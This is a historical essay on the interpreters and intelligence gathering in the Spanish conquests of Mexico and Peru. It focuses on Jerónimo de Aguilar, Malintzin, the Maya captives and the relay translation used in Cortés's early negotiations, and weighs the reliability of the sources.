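# Interpreters and intelligence gathering in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

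## Languages, sources and Spanish practice before 1519

Between 1519 and 1533, two small Spanish forces overthrew the largest states in the Americas, the Aztec empire in Mexico and the Inca empire in Peru. Neither Hernán Cortés, who commanded in Mexico, nor Francisco Pizarro, who commanded in Peru, could speak to the people he was invading. Both depended on a handful of interpreters, whom the Spaniards called *lenguas* (tongues), and on what local people told them, willingly or under force. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In *Intérpretes y traductores en el descubrimiento y conquista del nuevo mundo*, the translation scholar de la Cuesta (1992) thinks that without interpreters both commanders might have failed, as other conquistadors who lacked such help did.

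Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519. Memórica's *De Cozumel a Cempoala* gives his force as ten ships, four hundred soldiers and sixteen horses. He landed on the Gulf coast in April, set off inland on 16 August and entered Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica, on 8 November. Elliott's *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V* (1986) dates his capture of their ruler, Moctezuma, to six days later. The Mexica drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. Cortés returned with a far larger army of native allies, and the city fell on 13 August 1521. Pizarro reached Cajamarca, in the highlands of Peru, in November 1532 and seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa there on the 16th. He put Atahualpa to death in July 1533 and entered Cuzco, the Inca capital, that November.

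### The languages

Cortés understood only Spanish. The peoples of Mexico and its neighbours spoke hundreds of languages, according to the Center for History and New Media at George Mason University. On the coast he reached first, in Yucatán and Tabasco, people spoke Maya. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier in the company who later wrote a long account of the expedition, thought people in both regions spoke the same language. Modern linguists separate the Yucatec Maya of the peninsula from the Chontal Maya of Tabasco, though speakers of the two could evidently understand each other. The Totonacs lived farther up the Gulf coast, around Cempoala, and paid tribute to the Mexica. Their language was related to neither Maya nor that of the Mexica.

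Nahuatl was the main language inland. The Mexica and their enemies the Tlaxcalans both spoke it, and officials and merchants had spread it to provinces where the local people spoke other languages. One person with good Nahuatl could therefore talk to both Moctezuma and his enemies. No Spaniard in the company knew Nahuatl, so at first they used relay interpreting, in which two or more people translate in turn because none of them knows both speakers' languages. One interpreter translated Spanish into Maya, another translated the Maya into Nahuatl, and the answer came back the same way. If a Totonac lord spoke no Nahuatl, one of his own people had to translate between Totonac and Nahuatl.

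Quechua played a similar role in the Andes, but it served Pizarro less well. It was the language of Inca government, and many subjects learned it as a second language to deal with their rulers. On the northern coast, where the Spaniards first landed and Pizarro found his interpreters, people also spoke several local languages. De la Cuesta describes Felipillo, the most notorious of these interpreters, as a native of the island of Puná who learned Quechua in the port of Tumbes from people who were not native speakers either, and Spanish by listening to soldiers. By contrast, Malintzin, the enslaved Nahua woman who interpreted for Cortés, was a native speaker of Nahuatl.

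### Seizing people to make interpreters

The custom of capturing people and teaching them Spanish goes back to Columbus's first landing. Columbus had brought one interpreter, Luis de Torres, a converted Jew who knew Hebrew, Aramaic and some Arabic, in the hope that an Asian ruler would understand one of these languages. In November 1492 Torres walked inland in Cuba to look for such a ruler. According to Kurz's *Christopher Columbus and His Interpreters*, he found a settlement of some fifty huts, where he was welcomed festively but nobody understood him.

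In his journal entry for 12 October 1492, which de la Cuesta quotes, Columbus proposed taking six islanders to the king and queen so that they might "learn to speak". Some modern critics read this phrase as a denial that the islanders had a language. A month later he wrote, more practically, that he should carry off people from a river in Cuba so that they could interpret for the Christians when they returned.

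The captives were unwilling pupils. Kurz writes that two of the seven Columbus took on 14 October had jumped overboard by the 16th, and that Columbus let them go for fear of losing the islanders' friendship. Another fled before the end of the month. In November Columbus took men, women and children together because he thought the men would stay if their wives were aboard. On 27 November he complained that he did not know the language, that he often understood his captives to mean the opposite of what they said, and that he trusted them little because they kept trying to escape.

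Columbus's original journal is lost, and so is its only known copy. According to King's College London's *Introduction to Christopher Columbus, Journal of the first voyage*, knowledge of the voyage comes largely through Bartolomé de las Casas, who spent decades denouncing Spanish treatment of the Indians and so had good reason to keep Columbus's admissions of ignorance. Columbus had reasons to exaggerate what his captives told him, and he claimed that they guided his ships well. In *Las relaciones de Cristóbal Colón con los indios antillanos*, Ramos Gómez concludes that Columbus steered by his own deductions and other Spaniards' reports, and that he credited the Indians with good geography so that he could cite them as the source for places and peoples he hoped to find. Ramos Gómez argues that the captives' real work was interpreting, which was as difficult for ideas as for words, and going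 ahead to persuade villagers not to run away.

Columbus may have been the first to misuse interpreters in the Americas. Nobody on board could check a translation, so he could interpret it as he liked. Ríos Castaño's *Fictionalising interpreters* recounts a case from the second voyage. A young man from Guanahaní in the Bahamas, whom the Spaniards had baptised Diego Colón, told a chief in Cuba about the cities, churches and bullfights he had seen in Castile. Columbus also understood from him that beyond Camagüey lay a province where everyone had tails and therefore wore clothes. Nobody can now tell whether Diego Colón was repeating a story or had said something else.

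In their instructions of May 1493, Ferdinand and Isabella counted on the captives, who would by then know "much of our language", to help the friars convert the islanders. By December, Ramos Gómez finds, the expedition had two interpreters. Columbus had already put another survivor ashore with presents to speak well of the Spaniards in his home province.

Spaniards also learned languages by living among indigenous people. At the end of his first voyage, Columbus left about forty men on Hispaniola with orders to learn the language and customs and locate the gold mines, but he found them all dead when he returned. Miguel Díaz, an Aragonese fugitive from a murder charge, lived for three years with a woman chief on the same island and had two children with her. De la Cuesta relates that he then obtained his pardon by telling Columbus's brother about the gold of Cibao. Castaways learned languages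 in the same way, though not by choice, and one of them, Jerónimo de Aguilar, became the Maya link in Cortés's chain of interpreters.

Spanish expeditions commonly took captives by the 1510s. When Juan Ponce de León reached Florida in 1513, someone there spoke to him in Spanish. Villalba Fernández (2019), in the master's thesis *La figura del intérprete en el descubrimiento de América*, takes this as proof of earlier raids from the Antilles. The expeditions that sailed from Cuba to the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518 both brought back youths to train as interpreters. On 17 November 1526 the Crown codified the practice, allowing captains to seize up to two people on each voyage for interpreting and other tasks (Villalba Fernández, 2019). Pizarro's men were taking boys from the Peruvian coast in those same years.

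De la Cuesta compares the training to modern language immersion. The methods are similar, although these learners had been kidnapped. The young men learned Spanish hurriedly and had strong motives to desert or mislead their captors. Captains persisted with the practice because they had no quicker way to get an interpreter for a language no Spaniard had ever heard.

### The Requerimiento

From 1513 Spanish law required a captain to read out a demand for submission, the Requerimiento, before he made war on people in the Indies. The jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drew up the text. De la Cuesta notes that a notary and an interpreter both had to be present at the reading.

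In the English version of the Requerimiento in the Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?*, the captain begins by telling his listeners that God created the world and one man and one woman. He says that God put St Peter in charge of all mankind, and that a later pope gave these islands and this mainland to the rulers of Castile, as recorded in writings they may see if they wish. He asks them to take whatever time they need to understand and deliberate, and then to acknowledge the Church, the pope and the Crown. He warns that if they refuse or delay, he will make war on them, enslave them and their wives and children, and take their goods, and that the resulting deaths will be their own fault. He ends by asking the notary for a written record that he has said all this.

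In practice, it hardly mattered whether listeners understood the Requerimiento. Captains read it in Spanish, sometimes to sleeping villages and often out of earshot, according to the modern preface to Palacios Rubios, in *Documents of Colonization*. Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, the notary at what was probably the first reading in the Indies, in June 1514, told his commander that the Indians would not listen to this theology and that nobody there could explain it to them. He suggested putting the paper away until they had an Indian in a cage who could learn it at leisure. The text did have a legal effect on Spaniards, since the notary's record protected the captain at home whether or not anyone had understood him, so the Early Caribbean Digital Archive's description of it as closer to a ceremonial object than to a legal document seems slightly off. Even a good interpreter could not have made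 the listeners understand, since he would have had to find words for a pope and for a pope's right to give away their country. Interpreters faced this problem in Peru, where Felipillo had to put the Spaniards' demand to Atahualpa.

### What Velázquez told Cortés to find out

Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, signed Cortés's instructions on 23 October 1518, and such instructions were contracts. Quijano (2019) explains in *La organización de las expediciones de exploración y conquista* that the Crown had no large army to send overseas, so private captains raised the men and much of the money and received permission, duties and a promise of reward. Cortés was to gather information on the land and its people, free European captives, trade, and look for Juan de Grijalva's fleet, which had set out earlier that year. He had no permission to conquer or settle. According to Elliott, Velázquez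 could not grant that permission because he was still waiting for the king to license him.

In the extracts printed in Valero Silva's *El legalismo de Hernán Cortés como instrumento de su conquista* (1965), Velázquez told Cortés to describe the country, ask about gold, and find out whether it held Amazons or people with the faces of dogs. Cortés was also to learn whether the inhabitants had any sect, rite or ceremony, and whether they had "mosques" or *alfaquíes*, the Spanish word for Muslim scholars. Granada, the last Muslim state in Spain, had surrendered in 1492, and Velázquez was describing unknown religions in terms of Islam, the foreign religion he knew. An interpreter translating the question about mosques and *alfaquíes* into Maya would have had to guess what was being asked.

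In other orders, Velázquez assumed that Cortés could already make himself understood. Cortés was to tell the people of the coast that they should submit to the king, and that the natives of the islands had gladly done so and sent quantities of gold. He was to treat them well, since otherwise his errand would fail. Under cover of the search for Grijalva, he was to travel around all those lands and learn their "secret". Velázquez also wanted him to recover six Christians whom Indians were holding in Yucatán. The governor seems to have meant this as a rescue, but a Spaniard who had lived for years among Maya speakers would also be the kind of interpreter the Spaniards had not yet obtained by kidnapping.

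Elliott thinks that Cortés learned the fact he most needed only after landing on the Gulf coast at Easter 1519, when he heard that a powerful ruler named Moctezuma lived inland and that the coastal peoples were subject to him. From then on he was gathering intelligence for a conquest. His legal cover was a clause in his instructions, inserted at his own urging, that let him act in unforeseen cases as best served God and the Crown.

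### The witnesses

Almost everything known about the interpreters comes from people who found them useful in making an argument. Cortés is the earliest of these sources and the least forthcoming. The First Letter, of July 1519, went to Spain in the name of the new town council of Vera Cruz. Fitch (2004), in *Cortés Defends His Decision to Conquer Mexico*, attributes it to a committee of his supporters, while Elliott believes that he largely dictated it. Both say its purpose was to excuse his disobedience to Velázquez, and Elliott shows that it plays down the expeditions of 1517 and 1518, which had supplied the first Maya interpreters. Cortés wrote the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated 30 October 1520, after the Mexica had thrown him out of their capital, and he needed the king to believe that Moctezuma had already handed over the empire of his own will. He reports long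 speeches as if he had understood them without an interpreter. According to the Center for History and New Media, he mentions Malintzin twice in all his letters, and in the Second Letter he calls her only the tongue, an Indian woman of this land. Ríos Castaño's general explanation for such silences is that a third party in the room takes some of the credit from the great men.

Bernal Díaz gives Malintzin more credit than Cortés does, and calls her a great beginning to the conquest. Díaz was irritated by histories that gave Cortés all the glory, and he shares it generously with others. By the editor's account in Project Gutenberg's *Verdadera historia de los sucesos de la conquista de la Nueva-España*, Díaz sailed on all three expeditions, in 1517, 1518 and 1519. He finished his book only in the 1560s, and it was printed in 1632, long after his death. Ríos Castaño points out that he knew no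 Nahuatl and so could not judge Malintzin's translations himself. She also cites a scholar who suspects that he modelled his story of Malintzin's youth on the chivalric romance *Amadís de Gaula*.

Nahua writers produced Book 12 of the Florentine Codex under the direction of the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún. They began in the 1550s, working from the memories of old men in Tlatelolco, the sister city of Tenochtitlan, and the surviving manuscript dates from the 1570s. It is the fullest account in Nahuatl, and it reflects a Tlatelolcan view, praising the city's warriors and criticizing Moctezuma. Malintzin has an active role in it, calling from a palace roof for people to bring the Spaniards food or gold. The writers also recorded that Spanish had sounded strange and savage. The long speeches are literary compositions written a generation after the events, not transcripts.

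For Peru, the early witness is Francisco de Xerez, Pizarro's secretary, who was at Cajamarca and published his account in Seville in 1534. He wrote to defend his commander, and he describes interpretation as if it posed no difficulty. Pedro Cieza de León, a soldier, reached Peru some fifteen years after the events and questioned both Spanish veterans and Inca nobles. His section on the conquest stayed in manuscript for centuries. He is much more critical of Pizarro's men than Xerez is, but he blames Felipillo heavily for Atahualpa's death, so the Spaniards' fault in it becomes that they believed a liar. Garcilaso de la Vega, born in Cuzco in 1539 to a Spanish captain and an Inca noblewoman, grew up speaking Quechua, so he was the only one of the three who could say how something should have been expressed in it. His history of the conquest came out in 1617. He blames the disaster at Cajamarca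 on an ignorant interpreter and on ideas for which Quechua had no words, an explanation that blames neither his father's people nor his mother's. He is also the source of the account, repeated by de la Cuesta, that Felipillo learned bad Quechua in Tumbes.

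## Captured Maya interpreters and the castaway Jerónimo de Aguilar

When Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's three ships reached Yucatán in March 1517, nobody aboard spoke Maya. In *The Discovery and Conquest of Mexico*, Díaz del Castillo recalls a chief who kept repeating "cones catoche", meaning "come to my houses". The Spaniards named the place Cape Catoche, accepted the invitation and walked into an ambush, in which the first flight of arrows wounded fifteen of them. According to León Cázares (2015), in *Nuevas luces sobre un antiguo testimonio acerca de los mayas*, the name Yucatán also came from a confusion between languages. Farther along the coast, at Campeche, people asked by signs whether the strangers came from the sunrise, and said "Castilan, Castilan", which the Spaniards did not understand. The priests of Campeche then set fire to a pile of reeds and made the visitors understand,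 without words, that they must leave before it burned out.

In the fight at Cape Catoche the Spaniards took two prisoners, both cross-eyed, whom they baptised Julián and Melchior. The soldiers called them Julianillo and Melchorejo. The survivors of the expedition took the two men to Cuba, where they learned some Spanish, and in 1518 they returned to the coast as interpreters for Juan de Grijalva.

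### Grijalva's voyage, 1518

Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo describes Julianillo interpreting off the island of Cozumel in a chapter translated in Vassar College's *Of the second discovery made by the Adelantado Diego Velazquez*. On the first evening Julianillo shouted an invitation to five men in a canoe, who returned to land without answering. The next day two canoes came out to talk, and Grijalva had Julianillo ask about two Christians whom Julianillo believed to be in Yucatán. The islanders said that one had died of disease and the other was alive. Oviedo took these to be men lost on the 1517 voyage, and adds that the Spaniards wanted them back partly because they would have learned some of the language. The islanders may equally have meant Aguilar and his companion Gonzalo Guerrero, who had by then lived in Yucatán for seven years. In his instructions to Cortés five months later, Velázquez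 gave the number of Christians as six.

Díaz del Castillo gives a different account of the visit to Cozumel. The people of the town had fled, and Grijalva sent two old men to fetch the chief, but they never came back. Then a woman appeared who spoke the language of Jamaica, which Díaz and many of the soldiers knew well because it was the same as that of Cuba. Two years earlier, currents had carried her to Yucatán in a fishing canoe with ten men, and the Maya had sacrificed the men, including her husband. Grijalva gave her two days to bring the people in. He sent her rather than his own interpreters because their home was nearby and he expected them to run away. She came back alone and left with the ships.

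At Champotón, where the Maya had killed over fifty Spaniards the year before, Grijalva fought his way ashore, then released three prisoners with beads and an offer of pardon. When they did not return, the Spaniards concluded that Julianillo and Melchorejo had told the prisoners something quite different from what the captain had said. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. People had good reasons to stay away from Grijalva even if the translation was perfect. The old men of Cozumel had not returned either, and the Jamaican woman, whom nobody suspected, had failed on the same errand.

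The earliest printed report of the voyage contains the same suspicion. León Cázares notes that its author thought the interpreter sometimes deceived the Spaniards, but still recorded what he translated. This included a Campeche man's account of a place with many islands, where there were caravels and men like the Spaniards but with large ears. The pilots believed that Yucatán was an island. At the lagoon they called Puerto Deseado, three captives seemed to confirm this by describing an arm of the sea that people crossed in canoes to trade on the mainland. León Cázares thinks the captives were describing the ordinary canoe trade between Xicalango, on the Gulf coast, and Honduras. The Spaniards interpreted the answers to fit their own ideas of the region's geography, as had happened with Columbus's captives.

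The two interpreters did their best work on the river in Tabasco. Grijalva told the Maya there, through the interpreters, that they should take the emperor Charles as their lord. According to Díaz, they replied that they already had a lord, and that the Spaniards had only just arrived and knew nothing about them, yet wanted to give them another. The reply directly answered Grijalva, so his meaning got through on this occasion at least. The Maya on that stretch of coast also knew more about the Spaniards than the Spaniards knew about them. They knew how many people Grijalva had killed and wounded at Champotón a few days before, and warned him that they had 24,000 warriors ready.

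Past Tabasco the two Maya captives could not interpret, because people spoke Nahuatl. A governor appointed by Moctezuma received the Spaniards under the trees at the river they named Banderas. Grijalva bartered there by signs alone, and in six days obtained more than sixteen thousand dollars' worth of low-grade gold. On the way home his men collected over six hundred polished axes, which they took for poor gold until they learned in Cuba that they were copper. Grijalva also used another captive, baptised Pero Barba, who worked with Julianillo in a chain, each translating in his own language, according to Villalba Fernández. From the river Banderas he carried off a Nahuatl speaker, later baptised Francisco. Cortés took Francisco to Tabasco the following spring, but Francisco understood nothing of the local language and, nine months after his capture, was still answering questions about Mexico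 by signs.

### The letters from Cozumel

According to Díaz del Castillo, Julianillo was dead by the time Cortés reached Cozumel in February 1519, though Villalba Fernández writes that he had run away. That left Melchorejo, who spoke a little Spanish. Cortés's captain Pedro de Alvarado had arrived first, found the town empty, eaten forty of its fowls and taken some ornaments from a temple. Cortés returned the ornaments, paid for the fowls with beads and little bells, and had Melchorejo tell three captives to bring their people home. The chief and all his people came the next day. Melchorejo's limited Spanish was enough for such a simple message, particularly when the goods came with it.

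Cortés asked Díaz and another veteran of the 1517 expedition about the shouts of "Castilan" at Campeche, something Grijalva seems not to have thought of doing. He said he thought Spaniards might be living in the country, and had Melchorejo ask the chiefs of Cozumel. They all knew of such men, and said that chiefs two days' journey inland kept them as slaves. The chief of Cozumel advised Cortés to send a ransom with his letters, since the owners would expect payment. Cortés sent two messengers with letters and beads, and sent Diego de Ordás with two small ships to wait eight days off Cape Catoche.

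The letters took two days to reach Jerónimo de Aguilar. He carried the beads to his master, who let him go, and Aguilar then went to fetch Guerrero, five leagues away. By the time Aguilar got to the coast, Ordás had left, having waited a day longer than his allotted eight. Aguilar went back to his master's town. Cortés, furious with Ordás, gave up and sailed. The same morning, the ship carrying the cassava bread sprang a leak and began to sink, and the whole fleet put back to Cozumel. Aguilar heard of it, used the beads to hire a canoe and six rowers, and crossed to the island. If the ship had not leaked, Cortés would have gone on to Tabasco with Melchorejo as his only Maya interpreter.

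The soldiers who met the canoe took Aguilar for a Maya. He had a slave's cropped hair and a ragged cloak with an old Book of Hours tied up in it, and he carried a paddle on his shoulder. Cortés looked straight at him and asked where the Spaniard was. Aguilar squatted, as the Maya did, and said he was the Spaniard. After eight years among the Maya, he spoke Spanish haltingly.

Aguilar said he came from Écija, in Andalusia, and had taken holy orders. In 1511 he had left Darién, in Panama, for Santo Domingo with fifteen other men and two women. *Diaz del Castillo describes how the Spaniards found Geronimo de Aguilar*, Díaz's chapter in the fuller 2004 translation, also mentions a lawsuit in the colony and ten thousand gold dollars on board. The ship struck a reef, and currents carried the ship's boat to Yucatán, where the local lords divided the survivors among themselves. The Maya sacrificed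 many of them, others died of disease, and the two women died of overwork from grinding maize. Aguilar escaped by night from the people who meant to sacrifice him and reached the chief who kept him as a slave.

Other accounts give different numbers. Sadikov (2025) writes in *Malinche and the Conquest of Mexico* that the Maya sacrificed the captain and four others, while Aguilar escaped with six companions and was enslaved again near Tulum. But he identifies the captain as Pedro de Valdivia, who he says lived from 1497 to 1553. The captain would then have been fourteen at the time of the wreck and lived for four decades after the Maya sacrificed him, so Sadikov seems to have confused two men. Díaz, who was at Cozumel when Aguilar arrived, insists that his own account is the true one, not that of the historian Gómara, who had been Cortés's secretary.

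Cortés at once asked Aguilar about the country and its towns. Aguilar had lived there for eight years, but he replied that as a slave he knew only about cutting wood, drawing water and digging in the fields. He had once gone as far as four leagues from home, carrying a load that was too heavy for him, and had fallen ill. He understood that there were very many towns.

### Gonzalo Guerrero

In Díaz del Castillo's account, Guerrero, a sailor from Palos, refused to leave. He had a wife and three children, and his neighbours treated him as a chief and a captain in war. His face was tattooed and his ears pierced, and he asked what the Spaniards would say if they saw him like that. He wanted some of the green beads for his sons. His wife angrily called Aguilar a slave and told him to leave. Aguilar also told Cortés that Guerrero had suggested the attack on the Spaniards at Cape Catoche in 1517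 and had been there himself. Cortés said he wished he had Guerrero in his hands.

All of this must come from Aguilar, since no other Spaniard was present, and Díaz finished his book more than forty years later. The part about the ambush is the weakest, because Aguilar had never before travelled as far as Guerrero's town and was repeating what he had heard. Historians usually place Guerrero at Chetumal, in the far south of the peninsula, over two hundred kilometres from the coast opposite Cozumel and farther still from Cape Catoche. That doesn't fit a walk of five leagues either. Guerrero may have moved, or Díaz's distance may be wrong.

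A few later traces of Guerrero survive, though nothing in his own hand. Francisco de Montejo, who tried to conquer Yucatán, is supposed to have written to him in 1528 offering friendship and a pardon. Guerrero reportedly replied on the back of the letter that he could not come because he was a slave, even though he had a wife and children, and that the Spaniards had a good friend in him. This is hard to reconcile with Díaz's description of him as a chief and war captain, unless it was a polite excuse. In 1531 Maya captives told Montejo's lieutenant that Guerrero was dead, and Oviedo also reports that he was dead by 1532.

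In August 1536, Andrés de Cereceda wrote to the king from Honduras about a battle in which Pedro de Alvarado's men had defeated a local lord. Among the dead was a naked, tattooed Spaniard, killed by a gunshot, who had come from Chetumal with fifty canoes to help the defenders. Cereceda calls him Gonzalo Aroca. The historian Robert Chamberlain and others take him to be Guerrero, and therefore treat the captives' report of 1531 as false. They are probably right, since Chetumal is unlikely to have had many tattooed Spaniards called Gonzalo, but the identification remains an inference. There is less evidence for the campaigns historians attribute to him in the years between, and for his part in misleading Montejo. His refusal is the best attested fact about him, though the sources give two reasons for it, his family and his bondage.

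### Melchorejo's desertion

In March 1519 Cortés came to the river in Tabasco where Grijalva had traded peacefully, and found warriors crowding the banks. Aguilar asked from the boats for water, food and a chance to talk. Díaz del Castillo says the warriors grew more violent the more he talked. Cortés had Aguilar repeat the request before the royal notary, with a warning that any deaths would be the warriors' own fault, and then took the town by force. The next morning Melchorejo was missing. He had hung his Spanish clothes in a palm grove and escaped by canoe in the night.

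Cortés worried about what Melchorejo would tell the Maya. Within a day or so a prisoner told Aguilar that Melchorejo had gone to the chiefs and advised them to attack by day and night, because the Spaniards were few. Two more prisoners said that all the lords of the province would gather the next day to surround the camp, again on his advice. On this information Cortés landed his horses and marched out to meet them. The battle, at Cintla on 25 March, left more than eight hundred Maya dead, by Díaz's count. Afterwards the defeated chiefs named Melchorejo among those who had urged them to fight. When Cortés demanded him, they said he had fled, but the Spaniards later heard that they had sacrificed him because his advice had done them so much harm.

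Melchorejo, taken by force to learn Spanish, had also learned in two years with the invaders how many they were and how they lived. But he can't have started this war, because the people of Tabasco had armed before he reached them. According to Díaz, they did so because their neighbours at Champotón had called them cowards for giving Grijalva gold. The chiefs, speaking to a victorious enemy, also had reason to put some of the blame on a deserter. Melchorejo's advice seems to have been incomplete as well. He was right that the Spaniards were few, but a cavalry charge broke the Tabascan army at Cintla, where Díaz says the warriors took horse and rider for one animal. Melchorejo had sailed in the same fleet as the Spaniards' sixteen horses, so either he said nothing about them or nobody could picture what he described.

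### What Aguilar could and could not do

Aguilar had been with the fleet for less than a month, and he was already much more useful than Melchorejo had ever been. He translated directly between Maya and Spanish, and he wanted the Spaniards to win. He also knew how Maya lords dealt with each other, although he had claimed ignorance to Cortés. After Cintla he identified two prisoners who could carry messages and advised Cortés to free them. The chiefs answered by sending fifteen slaves with stained faces and ragged cloaks. Aguilar asked them sharply why they had come looking like that, and sent them home to say that if their masters wanted peace, chiefs should come for it, as was the custom. Thirty well-dressed chiefs arrived the next day.

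Aguilar almost certainly spoke Yucatec, although Fitch (2004) calls his language Chontal, the language of Tabasco. He had spent his captivity in the north-east of the peninsula, where people spoke Yucatec, and had hardly left his master's town. He could make himself understood in Tabasco, as could Julianillo and Melchorejo, both taken at Cape Catoche. Díaz del Castillo heard warriors in Tabasco shouting a word for "captain" that is recognisably the one Aguilar used for the lords of Yucatán. Aguilar's Yucatec was good enough there for discussing peace terms, though it may have worked less well for subtler matters.

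Aguilar knew no Nahuatl and had learned nothing about the inland empire during his captivity. When Cortés asked the chiefs of Tabasco where their gold came from, they pointed to the sunset and said "Culua" and "Mexico". Even with Aguilar there to translate, the words meant nothing to the Spaniards, and Díaz admits they paid little attention. The chiefs also gave Cortés twenty women, including Malintzin, and Aguilar interpreted the sermon before their baptism. When the fleet anchored at San Juan de Ulúa on 21 April, two canoes of Moctezuma's subjects came out to the flagship and asked for the chief. Malintzin understood them and pointed to Cortés.

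## Malintzin and translation through two interpreters

Nobody in the fleet seems to have known that Malintzin spoke Nahuatl until the canoes came out at San Juan de Ulúa. Cortés could have found out earlier, in Tabasco. *Personal Account, Bernal Díaz del Castillo* places the gift of the twenty women and the chiefs' talk of "Culua" and "Mexico" in the same meeting. While Francisco was answering Cortés by signs, Malintzin was in the camp and could have explained both words to Aguilar in Maya. But the Spaniards had accepted her as a present, and Cortés soon divided the women among his captains. He gave her to Alonso Hernández Puertocarrero because, Díaz says, she was good-looking, intelligent and "without embarrassment".

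Gómara, who later became Cortés's secretary, writes that once Cortés knew Malintzin understood Moctezuma's people, he took her aside with Aguilar and promised her more than her freedom if she translated truthfully between him and them. Gómara never went to Mexico, but he knew Cortés's version of events, and the bargain is plausible. She was in no position to refuse. Cortés must have made the offer through Aguilar, in Maya.

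### Her birth and her languages

Malintzin's original name is lost. The Spaniards baptised her Marina. Fitch (2004), in *Malinche*, explains her other names as mispronunciations: Nahuas replaced the Spanish r with an l and added -tzin, an ending of respect much like the Spanish "doña", and Spaniards then turned Malintzin into Malinche. Popular books often give her birth name as Malinalli, after a day in the Nahua calendar, and the historian Maurice Collis argued that her mother got rid of her because the day was unlucky. The linguist Frances Karttunen has rejected the name on linguistic grounds. According to Wood (2007), in *Contextualizing Malinche*, Malintzin's biographer Camilla Townsend thinks her parents probably called her something like Firstborn or Middle Child.

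In Díaz's account of her childhood, Malintzin's parents ruled the town of Painala, about eight leagues from Coatzacoalcos on the Gulf coast. Her father died, and her mother married a younger lord and had a son. The couple wanted the boy to inherit, so they gave the girl away by night to some people from Xicalango and passed off the body of a slave's child as hers. The people of Xicalango gave her to the Tabascans. Díaz says he met the mother and half-brother after the conquest, when Cortés passed through Coatzacoalcos on his way to Honduras. They wept because they thought Malintzin had sent for them to kill them, but she forgave them and gave them gold and clothes.

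In another translation of the chapter, *Díaz del Castillo Explains the Significance of Doña Marina* (2004), Díaz swears that all this is true and compares it with the story of Joseph and his brothers in Egypt. The comparison makes his account less convincing, because Joseph's brothers also sold him and faked his death, and he also forgave them when he had power over them. Malintzin pardons her family by saying they had not known what they were doing, which is close to Christ's words on the cross. Díaz may well have met her mother, but he cannot have witnessed what happened in Painala when Malintzin was a child.

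Townsend has better evidence for the birthplace. In the notes to *Malintzin's Choices* (2006), she cites three legal proceedings in which people who had known Malintzin swore that she came from the Coatzacoalcos region: a 1529 hearing on her son's admission to the knightly Order of Santiago, the Crown's investigation of Cortés, and her daughter's suit over an inheritance. The parties had different interests, and the daughter had no reason to lie about where her mother came from. The witnesses call the town Olutla, while Díaz calls it Painala. Gómara puts it in Jalisco, on the other side of Mexico, but he calls it Uiluta, so he probably had the right town and copied the region wrongly.

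Her noble rank is harder to establish. Diego de Ordás testified in 1529 that he had seen the noble families of Coatzacoalcos receive her as an equal. Townsend treats the statement as suspect because he was trying to prove that her son was noble, but she finds its detail convincing. Salvador de Madariaga, a biographer of Cortés, pointed out that the Spaniards called her "doña", a title that few women held even in Spain. Fitch suggests that both the Spaniards and the Mexica may have invented her rank because neither could easily accept a low-born woman in so important a position.

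*Doña Marina/La Malinche* (Valdeón 2013), a review of what historians and translation scholars have written about Malintzin, summarises Karttunen's argument. It rests on Malintzin's language skills rather than on anyone's word about her family. She interpreted between Cortés and Moctezuma, so she must have understood "lordly speech", the formal Nahuatl of rulers. Karttunen says ordinary Nahuas could not follow it by instinct because "one must be schooled in it".

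Karttunen's *Conventions of Polite Speech in Nahuatl* explains that Nahuatl uses ordinary grammar to express deference, so almost every polite form also has a plain meaning. For instance, the respectful way to say that a lord sleeps literally means that he makes himself sleep. Speakers also avoided direct statements and used inversion, politely saying the reverse of what they meant. An interpreter who took such phrases literally would report nonsense or, worse, something plausible but false.

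Her command of formal Nahuatl is the best argument for her rank, but it is inferred from the fact that the talks took place, since nobody wrote down a sentence of her Nahuatl. According to Díaz, she left home as a little girl, which allows little time for schooling. By the time she met Moctezuma, she had spent more than six months interpreting for Nahuatl-speaking lords and could have learned much of the style from them. But Diego Muñoz Camargo, a Tlaxcalan historian raised by people who knew her, says that she spoke the language of Olutla as well as Nahuatl and Maya. Townsend identifies that language as Popoluca. If most people in Olutla spoke Popoluca, a child with good Nahuatl is more likely to have come from a ruling family than a poor one. Some noble background therefore seems probable, but Díaz is the only source for the plot over the inheritance.

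### One exchange, step by step

On Easter Sunday 1519, three days after the fleet anchored, Moctezuma's governor Teuhtile came to the Spanish camp. According to Díaz, Cortés told him that the Spaniards were Christians and vassals of the emperor Charles, the greatest lord on earth, who had many princes under him. He said Charles had long heard of this country and its ruler and wanted the ruler's friendship, and he asked where he and Moctezuma could meet.

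Cortés said this in Spanish to Aguilar, who had to put it into Maya. For "emperor" he probably used the title of the lords he had lived under in Yucatán. To a Spaniard, a vassal was someone legally bound to a king, and the nearest equivalent in Maya or Nahua politics was a person or town that paid tribute. Maya had no word for "Christian". Aguilar, a cleric, could explain what one was, but only in the Maya he had learned as a slave.

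Malintzin then translated the Maya into Nahuatl. She could call Charles a *tlatoani*, a ruler, but the title literally meant "he who speaks", and many lesser lords held it besides Moctezuma. She had only recently become a Christian, after one sermon that she had also heard through Aguilar. Madariaga, who traces this speech through each interpreter, says that only God knows how she pictured emperors and Christians. He doubts that Cortés would have recognised his own ideas by the time they reached Teuhtile.

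Malintzin translated Teuhtile's answer into Maya, and Aguilar translated it into Spanish. Teuhtile said that Cortés had only just arrived and already wanted to speak to Moctezuma, and that Cortés should first take the present and then say what he wanted. This reply responds to Cortés's request to speak to Moctezuma, so the interpreters had conveyed the request. Díaz adds that Teuhtile spoke haughtily, but this is much harder to trust because Díaz knew neither Nahuatl nor Maya and could have taken that impression from Teuhtile's face or Aguilar's choice of words.

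Nobody present could check the whole exchange. Cortés understood only the Spanish, though he could see whether an answer fitted his question. Aguilar could compare what he had said in Maya with Malintzin's Maya reply, and ask her about anything odd, but he could not tell what she had said to Teuhtile. Malintzin could not tell whether Aguilar had translated Cortés accurately. Teuhtile understood only her Nahuatl, and could not know whether Cortés, Aguilar or Malintzin was responsible for anything strange in it. A wrong answer to a simple question would show up quickly, but an interpreter could leave something out, soften it or replace an unfamiliar idea with a familiar one without anyone else noticing.

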